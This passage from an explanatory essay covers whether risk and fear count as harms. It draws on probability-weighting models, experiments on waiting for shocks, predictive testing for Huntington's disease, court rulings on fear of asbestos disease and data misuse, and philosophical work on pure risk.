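Heidari and colleagues apply the model to pollution, adapting a scenario by the biologist Robert Sapolsky. A company can dump the same toxic waste in one of three ways. It can bury the waste beside a remote house, where the three residents get a deadly disease. It can spread the waste over a region, where a community faces an intermediate risk. Or it can vent the waste over a city of three million people, each of whom then has a one in a million chance of the disease. The expected number of deaths is three in each case. Theorem 1 shows that the middle option can have the lowest weighted total, and Heidari and colleagues suggest this may be why people react differently to the three stories.

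With b = 1, the model ranks exposing the community as better than the three certain deaths in the remote house only if the community is very small. The total is lowest, at 2.56, for four people who each face a 75 percent chance of death. Any group of nine or more scores above 3, the total for the three people in the house. If the community in the story has a few hundred residents, the model ranks their exposure as worse than the three deaths.

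The city's total comes to about 12,000, but that number depends on extending the curve far beyond the evidence. According to *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), nobody has measured how people weight probabilities below 1 percent. Extending another well-known curve with typical values makes a one in a million chance count 2,000 times too much, or 30,000 times too much with the most extreme participant's values. The city's total could then be anywhere from about 6,000 to 90,000.

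People may also ignore chances this small. Beckers and colleagues note that Kahneman and Tversky expected people either to neglect very unlikely events or to overweight them. In an example Beckers and colleagues give, a driver has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash at the speed limit and half that chance at 80 percent of the limit, yet most people prefer the faster speed even after hearing the figures. If the city's residents treat one in a million as zero, venting the waste has a weighted total of zero and becomes the best of the three options.

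Beckers and colleagues suggest that people tend to underweight rare dangers they know from experience and overweight those they know from a description. In a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, people seem to accept a one in a million risk of death for each of five million people who drive out to buy headache pills, but the same risk from poisonous gas seems worse to them than one person's death. Beckers and colleagues explain the difference by people's familiarity with driving but not with the gas. If they are right, the residents' reaction to the company's waste would depend on whether they have just read about it or have lived beside the chimney for years.

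### Two executioners and a blank cartridge

The closest match to the model is a method for sparing executioners' consciences. Firing squads traditionally gave at least one member a blank cartridge, so that nobody could be sure of having fired a fatal shot. For a time, some American states used a lethal injection machine with two sets of syringes and two switches. Two people threw the switches together, and a computer chose which set went into the prisoner and then erased the record. The harm here is the guilt of having killed someone. Each operator has a half chance of having done it, which follows the recommendation in Theorem 2. The model leaves out time, but that doesn't matter here because nobody ever finds out who did it.

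The use of a blank cartridge in a firing squad also fits. In a squad with four live rounds and one blank, each of the five members has an 80 percent chance of having fired a live round. With a = 0.65 and b = 1, the weighted total is 3.43, compared with 4 for four shooters who all know they fired live rounds. Adding a sixth shooter with a second blank would raise the total slightly, to 3.44.

The model may fit guilt better than other harms. Guilt depends partly on what a person believes he did, so making him less sure that he killed someone may actually reduce the harm. A burn or a cancer is just as bad for the victim whatever chance he had of escaping it.

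Another, simpler explanation for the machine is that two is the smallest number of operators that leaves each in doubt, and a third would have cost more. Heidari and colleagues present their examples as suggestive evidence and stress that they are not recommending any way of allocating harm. They call for research into how the people who make such policies perceive the chances. For the machine, researchers would need to know whether its designers considered a third operator and, if so, whether they rejected the idea because of cost or because three people with one chance in three each seemed worse.

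## Waiting for a shock or a diagnosis

Psychologists study how uncertainty feels by making volunteers wait for a painful electric shock and asking how stressed or anxious the wait makes them. Medical researchers have asked similar questions of people who may have inherited a fatal disease and can take a test to find out.

### Snakes under rocks

In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 healthy volunteers aged 19 to 35 played a guessing game. In each of 320 rounds, one of two rocks appeared on a screen and the volunteer guessed whether a snake was under it. A snake always came with a shock to the left hand. The researchers set the strength of the shock near the top of each volunteer's own pain scale. A correct guess earned five pence but did not prevent the shock.

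When one rock hid a snake 90 percent of the time, the other hid one 10 percent of the time. Every 26 to 38 rounds the odds shifted without warning, sometimes to 70/30 or 50/50, so the volunteers had to keep learning. They also rated their stress 65 times. De Berker and colleagues used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a snake was at each moment, then looked for what best predicted the stress ratings.

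The best predictor of stress was p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a shock as the person saw it. This comes to 0.25 when p is 50 percent, 0.09 when p is 10 or 90 percent, and zero when the person is sure either way. Stress was highest when a shock seemed as likely as not. The volunteers' pupils also widened then, and their skin conducted electricity better, a sign of sweating. Their own estimates of the odds predicted stress better than the true odds did. The formula was the best of four candidates for an estimated 41 percent of people.

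Because the two rocks had opposite odds, a volunteer who saw each equally often got a shock in about half the rounds, whatever the odds were. The odds affected only how well she could predict the shocks. So the experiment does not show that living with a 90 percent risk is as comfortable as living with a 10 percent risk. Stress also rose with the number of shocks a volunteer had just received, and outside the laboratory people at high risk get hurt more often.

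Later experiments have varied other features of the wait. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), in *Dread of uncertain pain*, used one cue that always preceded a shock, one that did so half the time and one that never did, and found that the half-the-time cue made people highly anxious. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *A neural signature for the subjective experience of threat anticipation under uncertainty*, also varied the timing and number of shocks. A white cue meant safety. After a blue cue, two shocks might come at eight seconds. After a purple cue, two might come at any time between six and ten seconds, and after a red cue there might be two or three. In separate groups of 44, 30 and 50 people, anxiety rose at every step from white to red. The rise from purple to red may partly reflect the threat of a third shock, though, and none of the cues guaranteed a shock, so the experiment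 cannot show whether uncertainty is worse than knowing a shock will come.

Not knowing when a threat would come also raised distress during the wait in a larger sample, by about 0.7 standard deviations among the 295 people in *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*. Uncertain timing raised their distress somewhat even when they were waiting for something harmless.

*Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance* gives a reason why uncertain timing is so unpleasant. Suppose a countdown runs 3, 2, 1, 0. People who know that the shock comes at 0 are safe until then. If the shock is equally likely to come at any of the four points, its chance is a quarter at the first and, as long as it hasn't come, rises to a third, then a half, then 1. These chances add up to 2.08, compared with 1 when people know the timing, although there is only one shock either way. Men under the old draft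 had a similar experience, since their risk grew with each safe year.

### Getting it over with

People also dislike waiting for a harm that they know is coming. In *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006), volunteers waited for shocks in a brain scanner, and some dreaded them so much that they chose a stronger shock over a longer wait. Even when the volunteers had no choice, activity in pain-related parts of the brain rose at a different rate in these people than in those who dreaded the shocks only mildly. The formula p × (1 − p) measures only uncertainty, which is zero when a shock is certain, so it leaves this out. Tom would feel this dread if the manager told him on Monday that he was going to the valve.

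Most people seem to feel some dread while waiting for pain. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, 26 of 33 people who faced real shocks preferred the same pain sooner and would accept more pain to hasten it. A second experiment, about imaginary dental appointments, found a similar pattern. Longer delays made people keener to get the pain over with, until further delay made little difference. The best-fitting explanation was that dread grows exponentially as the pain approaches, so most of it falls in the last part of the wait. If dread doubles every day and reaches one unit on the final day, total dread is 1 unit for a one-day wait, 1.875 for a four-day wait and just under 2 for a month's wait.

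If that is right, Adler's proposal to put the same price on every day of fear would overstate the harm of long waits. Under his method, a thirty-day warning would be seven and a half times as bad as a four-day warning, but in the example it is hardly any worse. However, the people in these experiments knew that the pain was coming and that it would soon be over. Someone waiting to learn whether she will die may not be able to put it out of her mind until the last few days.

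### Feelings about the future as part of the present

In standard expected utility theory, a person values a future harm by its size and probability, and the time spent waiting for it doesn't matter. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the theory to people who have feelings about an uncertain outcome before it arrives. A simple example has two periods. In the first, a person waits and can't change what will happen, but she may take a test that reveals it. In the second, she suffers a harm of 10 units with a probability of one half.

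The expected harm is 5 units with or without the test, so if she cannot use the result to make better plans, she has no reason under standard theory to want the test or avoid it. If her feelings in the first period also count, her choice depends on how much she suffers at each probability. Without the test, she waits with an even chance of harm. With it, half the time she learns that she is safe and stops worrying, and half the time she learns that the harm is certain. The three people below are equally distressed by an even chance but differ in how they would take bad news.

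| Person | Distress at an even chance | Distress after bad news | Average distress with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Ann should take the test, because even bad news would distress her less than doubt. Ben should take it too, since his average distress falls from 3 to 2, but he will regret it if the news is bad. Cara is better off not knowing. The test lowers average distress whenever distress at certain bad news is less than twice the distress at an even chance. If the stress formula from the snake game fully described distress, everyone would be like Ann, because certainty would bring no stress. But some people chose a stronger shock over a wait, which suggests that some would be more like Ben or Cara.

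Caplin and Leahy also show that such feelings can make a person's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a patient can have a treatment that will certainly do her 2 units of harm, or an operation with a one in ten chance of doing 10. The operation has the lower expected harm, 1 unit, but she would suffer 3 units of dread in the weeks before it. Beforehand, she therefore prefers the certain harm. On the day, the weeks of dread are over whatever she chooses, so she prefers the operation. If she foresees that she will change her mind, she will dread the operation all along.

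### A test for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually damages movement, thinking and mood, usually starting in adulthood. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and can live for years at this probability, which the volunteers in the snake game found most stressful. *Understanding the decision to take the predictive test for Huntington disease* (1991) reports interviews with forty people at this risk who had asked for the test. They mostly wanted to be less anxious and uncertain and to plan their lives better, and they expected the test to do them more good than harm.

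Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme. The risk went up for 37 of them, went down for 58 and stayed the same for 40. All of them filled in questionnaires about distress, depression and well-being before testing, and again 7 to 10 days, six months and a year after their results.

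People with good news were less distressed at every follow-up than before testing. People with bad news showed no significant change at any single follow-up, though their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. People whose risk had not changed reported lower well-being at every follow-up than at the start. After a year they were more depressed than both other groups, including the people who now expected to get the disease.

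This looks like strong evidence that doubt can be worse than bad news, though there are other possible explanations. Everyone had counselling before and after, and people who expect to be crushed by a bad result probably avoid testing programmes. The 40 people without a new result had joined a programme that might have given them an answer, so they may have been disappointed as well as uncertain. Their low spirits may not be typical of people at risk who have never sought a test. The groups may also have differed from the start.

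In some later studies, people coped less well with bad news. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* compared 33 carriers with 65 non-carriers in the Netherlands who had been tested for Huntington's or for one of two inherited diseases that cause strokes. Distress was low overall and the groups did not differ at the first follow-up, but by the second the carriers were more distressed.

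Evidence on BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, is also mixed. In *Assessing Psychological Morbidity in Cancer-Unaffected BRCA1/2 Pathogenic Variant Carriers*, a review, two studies found known carriers less distressed than untested members of high-risk families. Two others found that distress had risen one or three years after the result. Average scores stayed below the threshold for clinical significance, but averages can hide individual distress, and in one study almost 20 percent of people were above the threshold after three years. A BRCA result also leaves more doubt than a Huntington's result, because many carriers never develop cancer and those who do cannot know in advance when it will start.

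### Why most people at risk decline

*Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease* cites estimates that between 17.4 and 24 percent of people at risk take the test. So the studies of tested people describe a minority, perhaps those who find uncertainty hardest to bear.

Cost does not explain why the rest decline. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, note that the test is cheap and perfectly predictive. They found that people were more likely to take it as their risk of having the disease rose. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, while people with a confirmed diagnosis behaved differently.

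Oster and colleagues explain this with a model of optimal expectations, in which people partly choose what to believe. An optimistic belief makes the present more pleasant but leads people to plan badly. Someone with an even chance of the disease who manages to believe the chance is one in ten has little to dread, and a test might take that comfort away. As the true risk rises, planning on a false belief does more harm, so the test becomes more attractive. Cara, by contrast, knows her true chances and declines the test because she fears certainty. But someone like Cara would still plan for possible illness, and the untested people in the study mostly did not, which favours the account of Oster and colleagues.

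Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, propose a medical explanation for some of this optimism. Huntington's can damage parts of the brain that people need to notice their own symptoms, so a person may sincerely believe he is well. This could explain why people with early signs of the disease play them down, but not why so few people take the test. Out of a hundred people at even risk, about fifty do not carry the gene. Even if as many as 24 of the hundred took the test and all 24 were non-carriers, about 26 non-carriers would still have declined it, and the disease could not have affected their judgement.

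### Sharing out the worry

These findings change how the earlier allocations compare. If stress follows p × (1 − p), the total stress when n people face equal chances of one harm is 1 − 1/n. For the hundred people in Heidari and colleagues' example, that gives 0 for naming Bob, 0.5 for the coin toss with Chloe, 0.67 for the draw among three and 0.99 for the open lottery. The open lottery is about twice as bad as the coin toss, whereas on the weighting curve it was more than seven times as bad. The total also stays below 1 however many people join the draw. If dread is proportional to the chance of harm, it adds the same amount to all four options and doesn't change their order. But the odds in the snake game went no lower than 10 percent, so applying the formula to a 1 percent chance is a guess.

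The formula also implies that reducing a risk need not reduce worry by as much. Cutting everyone's chance of harm from 50 to 25 percent halves the expected harm but lowers stress by only a quarter. Cutting it from 90 to 45 percent nearly triples stress, because it leaves people who were almost resigned to the harm unsure whether it will happen. They would still have good reason to welcome the change, but a policymaker who counted only stress would have to call it a mistake. This is a reason to count the harm separately.

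The timing of news affects who worries. Suppose the factory manager draws lots on Monday and announces the result at once. Nine workers can relax, and the tenth has four days to dread the valve. If she draws on Friday, all ten may worry until then. The early draw probably produces less distress in total, but it puts all of it on the worker who will also be burned. Someone who gives extra weight to people who are worse off, as Adler proposes, could reasonably prefer the late draw.

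The manager might instead hold the draw on Monday, give each worker a sealed envelope and let them decide whether to look. This would suit both Ann and Cara, but workers who look may reveal the result to those who don't. If nine workers open their envelopes and celebrate, the tenth knows his result without opening his. Families face the same problem with Huntington's. A woman whose grandfather had the disease may want the test while her father does not, and if she has inherited the gene from her father, he must carry it too.

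People who face equal chances of harm do not worry equally either. Liu and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about intolerance of uncertainty felt more anxious while waiting for a possible shock, though people who were anxious in general did not. In the snake game, the volunteers whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely also guessed better, so some of that stress may help people learn about a danger. The workers have nothing to learn while they wait for a draw, and those who hate uncertainty will have a worse week. The manager could reduce the total worry by drawing only among the calmer workers, but they would then face a higher chance of a burn because of their temperament.

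## Fear of harm before courts and regulators

When people say they are living in fear, courts and government agencies have to decide whether the fear is itself a harm that someone must study, prevent or pay for, apart from the thing people are afraid of. American and British judges have mostly said no, though they have usually accepted that the fear was real.

### A reactor that had not failed

Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, had two nuclear reactors. On 28 March 1979 one suffered a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. No dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, and many residents stayed away for several days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered the owner to keep the undamaged reactor shut until the commission decided whether the plant was safe to run.

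People Against Nuclear Energy, a residents' association, opposed the restart. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. et al. v. People Against Nuclear Energy et al* (1983) lists the members' complaints, including anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers. The residents argued that nobody could recover while the reactor might reopen, and that doctors, teachers and businesses would avoid the area. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The Act does not stop an agency from going ahead, so the residents were only asking the Commission to study their distress, which it refused to do. In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), a federal appeals court told the Commission to find out whether the psychological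 effects were significant enough to need a new environmental statement.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Both sides agreed that health under the Act includes mental health, but Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Act concerns the physical environment and covers an effect on people only if it is closely connected to a physical change. The Commission had considered the low-level radiation, fog and warm water that restarting the reactor would release, as well as the effects of an accident. The residents' distress, however, would come from their awareness that an accident was possible. Rehnquist thought this extra step put the distress outside the Act, because a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world."

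That is true of the accident but not of the ulcers, because a resident who was sick with worry was already sick, whether or not the reactor ever failed. The Court did not deny this. Its ruling concerned what Congress had asked agencies to study. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, added that distress could count if a physical change caused it by directly affecting the senses. On that reading, the Commission would have to consider a neighbour's sleeplessness if noise from the plant caused it, but not if fear of a meltdown did.

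Rehnquist also gave practical reasons. Agencies would have to pay for psychiatric expertise and would have less to spend on protecting air and water. They would also struggle to distinguish people whom a risk had made ill from people who were upset because they disliked a policy. Other plaintiffs had already tried to make agencies study the risk of crime from a jail or from low-income housing, and they could just as easily have said that fear was damaging their health. The difficulty of separating such claims is probably his best argument, because some fear of new neighbours is prejudice, and an agency that counted all distress alike would have to count that too. But this is a reason to distinguish between fears, and the Court's rule excluded everyone, including the worst-affected residents of Harrisburg.

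### Dust without disease

Damages cases raise the issue more directly, because a successful claimant receives money for the fear itself. Many of these cases concern asbestos. The diseases it causes usually appear 20 to 40 years after exposure, so a worker can wait decades to find out whether he will get one.

Michael Buckley was a pipefitter for the Metro-North railroad in the steam tunnels under Grand Central Terminal. For three years he spent about an hour each working day stripping asbestos insulation from pipes, and he and his colleagues came out so white with dust that people called them the snowmen of Grand Central. According to the opinions in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), reproduced on FindLaw, his fear of cancer began in 1987, when the railroad sent him to an asbestos awareness class. His experts estimated that the exposure had added 1 to 5 percentage points to his risk of dying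 from an asbestos-related disease. He had no symptoms, but he sued the railroad for his distress and the cost of medical check-ups. The railroad admitted negligence.

The federal law on injuries to railroad workers allows damages for emotional distress if the worker suffered a "physical impact" or was in immediate danger of one. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, held that breathing in dust that might cause disease decades later did not count as a physical impact, so Buckley could recover nothing for his fear unless he developed symptoms. Earlier cases had allowed damages after events such as car crashes and a train narrowly missing someone, so a worker could recover for a few seconds of terror beside the track but not, without symptoms, for years of worry about cancer.

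Breyer's main concern was how a jury could judge such a claim. Buckley had kept working with insulation when he could have transferred, had kept smoking against his doctors' advice, and had not seen a psychologist. He might not have been very frightened, or he might only have needed the job and found it hard to quit smoking. Breyer also asked how anyone could tell whether a strong reaction was reasonable when a person's chance of dying of cancer rose from, say, 23 to 28 percent. About 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, so the number of possible claims was very large. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought that being coated in asbestos was plainly a physical impact, but she agreed that Buckley should lose on this point because he had no objective evidence of severe distress.

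Buckley's claim for the cost of medical check-ups did not depend on his feelings, since a doctor can say which tests an exposed person needs. Ginsburg would have allowed the claim, but the majority rejected it, at least as a single payment in advance. Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200, while people already ill from asbestos had been settling with one group of manufacturers for an average of about $12,500.

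### Fear that comes with an injury

Six years later, in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers et al* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that damages for pain and suffering could include the same fear of cancer when workers were already ill. The six retired or former railroad workers had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that causes breathlessness and coughing but is not cancer. Ginsburg, now writing for the majority, compared them to people bitten by dogs, whom courts had long compensated for the fear of rabies even after the wound healed.

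The railroad and the federal government had argued that the law did not need to pay a worker for his fear of cancer, because he could sue again if he got it. Ginsburg replied that this left out the worker who is afraid for the rest of his life and never gets cancer. He would have no grounds for a second lawsuit, and his fear, which is his whole loss, is just as bad for him as it would have been if the cancer had come.

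The same reply would seem to help Buckley, who might also worry for decades and stay healthy. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that asbestosis does not cause cancer, and that workers with and without it can become afraid in the same way, when a doctor tells them what their exposure may lead to. Ginsburg answered that people with asbestosis face a much greater danger. According to evidence at trial, about one in ten of them die of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. They are also few compared with the people who have merely breathed the dust. So asbestosis serves partly as proof that the fear is reasonable and partly as a limit on the number of claims.

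Kennedy's other objection was about fairness. Asbestos claims had already driven 57 companies into bankruptcy, and he feared that payments for fear would use up the money before the people who developed cancer could sue. Suppose a thousand workers were exposed, fifty of them will get cancer, and a fund holds $10 million. If the fund pays only those who fall ill, each receives $200,000. If it first pays every worker $4,000 for worry, the fifty receive $120,000 each, plus the $4,000. The 950 workers who stay healthy gain a little at the expense of those who suffer both the worry and the disease. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would choose the first scheme. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, though, each worker's expected payment is $10,000 under either scheme, so the aim of giving everyone an equal share of the fund doesn't favor one scheme over the other.

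The majority thought courts could control the cost by requiring proof that the fear was "genuine and serious". The evidence of fear in this case was thin. One of the six men had not mentioned any concern about cancer, and another was more afraid of being short of breath. Yet the jury had awarded each man between about $770,000 and $1.2 million before deductions, and nobody can tell how much of that was for fear because the railroad had not asked for a breakdown. Courthouse News' *High Court Overturns $5M Award to Worker* reports that in 2009 the Court enforced the requirement by setting aside a verdict for an electrician with asbestosis, because the judge had not told the jurors about the requirement.

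### Nought plus nought

British courts had for a time been more generous than American ones. Exposure to asbestos often produces pleural plaques, patches of thickening on the membrane around the lungs. They almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse, but they show that a person has breathed in asbestos. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)* that from the 1980s judges treated the plaques, the risk of future disease and the worry about it together as one injury. Workers received £12,500 to £20,000 in final settlement, or £5,000 to £7,000 while keeping the right to claim again if they fell ill.

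A final award is an ex ante remedy that pays every claimant something for the risk of disease, so those who stay healthy get more than they turn out to need and those who fall ill get far less. The smaller award pays claimants now for their worry and leaves them to be compensated for the disease later, only if it develops.

Insurers took ten test cases to court in 2005. The High Court reduced the sums but upheld the principle, and the Court of Appeal then rejected the claims by two to one. According to the Law Gazette's *Issue of principle*, the majority relied on policy. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co Ltd and Another* cites Lord Wensleydale's 1861 remark that the law cannot value mental pain or anxiety when an unlawful act causes nothing else.

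In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, unanimously dismissed the workers' appeals. A negligence claim needs proof of damage, and the court held that plaques with no effect on a person are not damage, and neither is a risk or ordinary anxiety about it. "Nought plus nought plus nought equals nought," said Lord Scott. The men's anxiety counted for nothing because of a legal rule, not because the judges found it trivial. Medical experts put their risk of a serious asbestos disease at around 5 percent.

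One of the men, Mr Grieves, had feared asbestos disease for years, and he became clinically depressed when he learned, some thirty years after leaving the job, that he had plaques. Depression is a recognised illness, so he could prove damage. He lost because an employer may assume that its workers have reasonable fortitude, and the judges did not think it foreseeable that such a person would become mentally ill at the news. Together the two rulings leave very little room for a claim, because ordinary worry is not damage and the employer did not have to foresee a reaction severe enough to count as damage.

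Insurers welcomed the decision. The Law Gazette quotes Dominic Clayden of Norwich Union, who said the issue was whether the "worried well" should receive compensation, and warned that people might otherwise claim for anxiety about mobile phones or genetically modified crops. The comparison is unfair to the asbestos workers, whose employers had negligently exposed them to a substance known to kill people. Plaques rarely cause symptoms, so most people learn of them only from a scan. A better argument for the insurers is that compensating people for plaques gives them a reason to seek out frightening news that doctors can do little about.

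The Scottish Parliament sided with the workers, passing an Act in 2009 under which plaques count, and have always counted, as "actionable harm", the phrase recorded in vLex's *AXA General Insurance Company Ltd v Lord Advocate*. Insurers challenged the Act and lost in the UK Supreme Court's *AXA General Insurance Limited and others v The Lord Advocate and others* (2011). The court said that judges should respect an elected body's view of social policy unless it is plainly without reasonable foundation, and noted that claimants still had to prove their employer's negligence. But because the Act treats plaques as the injury, a Scottish worker with the same exposure and as much worry gets no compensation for that worry if his scan is clear.

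### When a fear is well founded

European data protection law expressly allows compensation for non-material damage. In 2019 hackers published the personal data of more than six million people, which they had taken from Bulgaria's tax agency. One of those people sued for about €510 in compensation for the fear that somebody would misuse the data. In case C-340/21 (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a fear can be damage in itself, even if nobody has misused the data. The claimant must prove the fear, and the national court must check that it is well founded, given the circumstances and the person concerned.

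In January 2024 the same court held in case C-687/21 that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse did not meet the test. A shop had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person but got it back within about half an hour, and it was clear that he had not read it. The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), in which a pensions administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to old addresses. A judge had struck out most of the claims because the officers could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes. The Court of Appeal revived them, holding that an officer need not prove that a stranger had read the statement, but could recover for fear of misuse only if the fear was objectively well founded.

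The American test, "genuine and serious", concerns how strongly a person feels the fear, while the European test, "well founded", concerns the reasons for it, although the trial judge in the Ayers case also told the jury that the fear had to be reasonable. Buckley would have had a good case under the European test, since his exposure was heavy and his own experts could quantify the danger. The residents of Portney's Happyville, who sincerely fear a harmless contaminant, would pass the American test and fail the European one.

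### What a regulator should pay to end a groundless fear

Courts can reject a frightened person's claim when nobody has done anything wrong, but a regulator deciding whether to clean polluted water has to put some value on the result. American agencies routinely put prices on deaths, illnesses and injuries but hardly ever on fear. Adler's price for each day of fear would fill that gap.

Most of the million dollars a year that Happyville's residents would pay between them is presumably for protection from cancer, which a filter could not give them because the water is harmless. Adler's approach values relief from distress separately. Suppose each resident worries on a hundred days a year and avoiding a day of worry is worth $1. The filter then provides $100,000 a year in relief from worry and no benefit from preventing cancer. It is worth building if it costs $60,000 a year but not if it costs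 $300,000. On these assumptions, the right answer to Portney's question lies between nothing and the full million.

People who would give fear of harmless water no weight have several reasons. The money a government spends cleaning that water could save lives if it went to roads or hospitals. Campaigners and companies that sell filters would gain by frightening people, since each new fear would raise the official estimate of the benefits of acting on it. And cleaning the water may confirm people's belief that it was dangerous, so that the next town starts to worry too.

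The opposing argument is that a day of dread is unpleasant whatever its cause. An agency that ignored it would treat the residents' suffering as a penalty for being wrong about toxicology. Their mistaken belief can also have ordinary costs. If half the town buys bottled water at $200 a year each, a filter would save another $100,000 a year, which can be counted without putting a price on anyone's feelings. If the residents tax themselves to buy the filter, officials need a strong reason to stop them, and the residents' being mistaken may not be enough. Their case is much weaker if they want other towns to pay.

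A regulator could also tell people the truth, which may cost less than protecting them from a risk that does not exist. Suppose an information campaign costs $20,000 a year, against $60,000 for the filter, and avoiding a day of fear is still worth $1. The filter ends all the fear, for a net gain of $40,000, so the campaign does better only if it reassures more than 60 percent of the residents. In Portney's story it probably would not, since the experts' findings have not calmed the residents. The choice between the two depends on how well the campaign works, which is no reason to leave fear out of the calculation. A regulator who gave fear no value would count no benefit from the campaign either.

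### Equal danger and unequal fear

Paying people for fear has a less obvious drawback when the danger is real. Buckley breathed asbestos for about two years before the class without fearing it. A regulator who counted only his days of fear would have judged the class a harm and the railroad's silence a benefit. The class also gave him a respirator, though a badly fitting one, and a reason to see a doctor, and any sensible analysis would include those benefits. But where nothing can be done about a past exposure, a regulator who counted days of fear would have reason to keep quiet.

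Counting fear can also affect who gets protected. Suppose two districts have equally contaminated water and equal populations, but there is money for only one filter. A local newspaper has covered the problem in one district, while people in the other have never heard of it. The expected illness is the same in both, so if fear counts at all, the filter goes to the informed district. People in the other district face the same danger but are less able to protect themselves, because they do not know to boil or buy their water. They are also likely to be poorer and less well organised, if those are the reasons nobody has told them.

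In the Ayers case, the judge told the jurors that they could award damages for fear of cancer but not for an increased risk of it. According to the trial evidence, a smoker with asbestosis had a 39 percent risk of dying from lung cancer, compared with about 2.5 percent for a non-smoker. A non-smoker who thought about cancer constantly could therefore recover for his fear, while a smoker who preferred not to think about it could not, although his risk was about fifteen times greater.

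A regulator could avoid the worst of this by telling both districts first and then comparing them, though this would frighten more people. It could also use fear only to choose between options that protect people equally well. The informed district would then not win merely because it was informed, but Happyville would get nothing. Adler's standard price already removes one source of unfairness by valuing a rich person's day of fear the same as a poor person's. However, an anxious person can still have more such days than a calm one. The British rule about reasonable fortitude deals with that by ignoring any reaction that a person of ordinary toughness would not have, but it left Mr Grieves, who had suffered most, without a remedy.

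## A drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian

Buckley knew that he had breathed asbestos, so he could at least sue over his fear. People also run risks that they never learn about and that never injure them. In Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), Beth drinks too much, drives home with slow reflexes, swerves a few times, and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the pavement. Adam never notices her. He suffers no realised harm, because the car does not touch him, and no felt uncertainty, because he never worries about it.

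A *pure risk* is a risk that never turns into harm. Rowe uses the term only for risks that the endangered person also knows nothing about, which excludes cases where the risk causes fear. If a neighbour told Adam ten years later that Beth had nearly hit him with her car, he would probably think he had a complaint against her. The complaint is harder to identify, since his life went exactly as it would have if she had taken a taxi.

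### Harming and wronging

The philosophers who disagree about such cases mostly share a definition of harm from Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law. He holds that something harms a person when it sets back one of her legitimate interests, such as her interest in health or in freedom from coercion. Wronging her means violating her rights or treating her in a way that nobody could justify to her. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani, 2017) gives examples of harm without wronging and of wronging without harm. A man who grabs a woman to push her out of traffic may bruise her without wronging her. A man who breaks a promise wrongs the person he made it to, even if she ends up better off.

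Hardly anyone in the debate doubts that Beth wronged Adam. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, starts from a similar case, in which Bill puts a gun to the head of a sleeping man, Joe, and pulls the trigger for fun. The gun had a one-in-six chance of firing and did not fire. Most people would call this wrong even before learning whether Joe survived. They may be less sure whether Bill also harmed him.

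Whether a pure risk is a harm matters for compensation, because many people think a wrongdoer owes it only to those she has harmed. Negligence law follows the same rule, which *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2022) challenges. The question also matters for how a policymaker should add up the effects of a decision. If a pure risk is a harm, Beth's drive left one more person worse off than the accident figures show.

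### Preferences, options and dignity

Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. She defines a person's risk as how often people in the same position come to harm. If an owner fails to repair an aeroplane's engine, the passengers join a group who die more often than people who fly in sound planes, and they would rather belong to the safer group. On her view, thwarting that preference makes their lives go worse, and a safe landing does not undo the harm. Adam would presumably also have preferred to walk home without a drunk driver nearby.

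Zhou (2024) defends a similar view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, while accepting that it is widely unpopular. In *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, Zhou argues that a person suffers harm when her well-being falls below its previous level, and that on a desire-based account of well-being an unwanted risk is enough to lower it. Adam would then be worse off once Beth turned into his street than he was a minute earlier, although he feels just the same.

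A weakness of these views is that Adam's wish to avoid the risk seems to depend on his wish not to be hit. A woman might want a dry Saturday only so that she can paint her fence. If she is called away for the weekend and it rains, she doesn't get the weather she wanted, but she is no worse off. Adam's wish looks similar, because he wanted to avoid danger only to avoid injury, and he wasn't injured. Someone who dislikes danger in itself would have a better claim to have been harmed. But Beth seems to have wronged an ordinary pedestrian just as much, and she would have wronged a baby, who has no wishes about risk.

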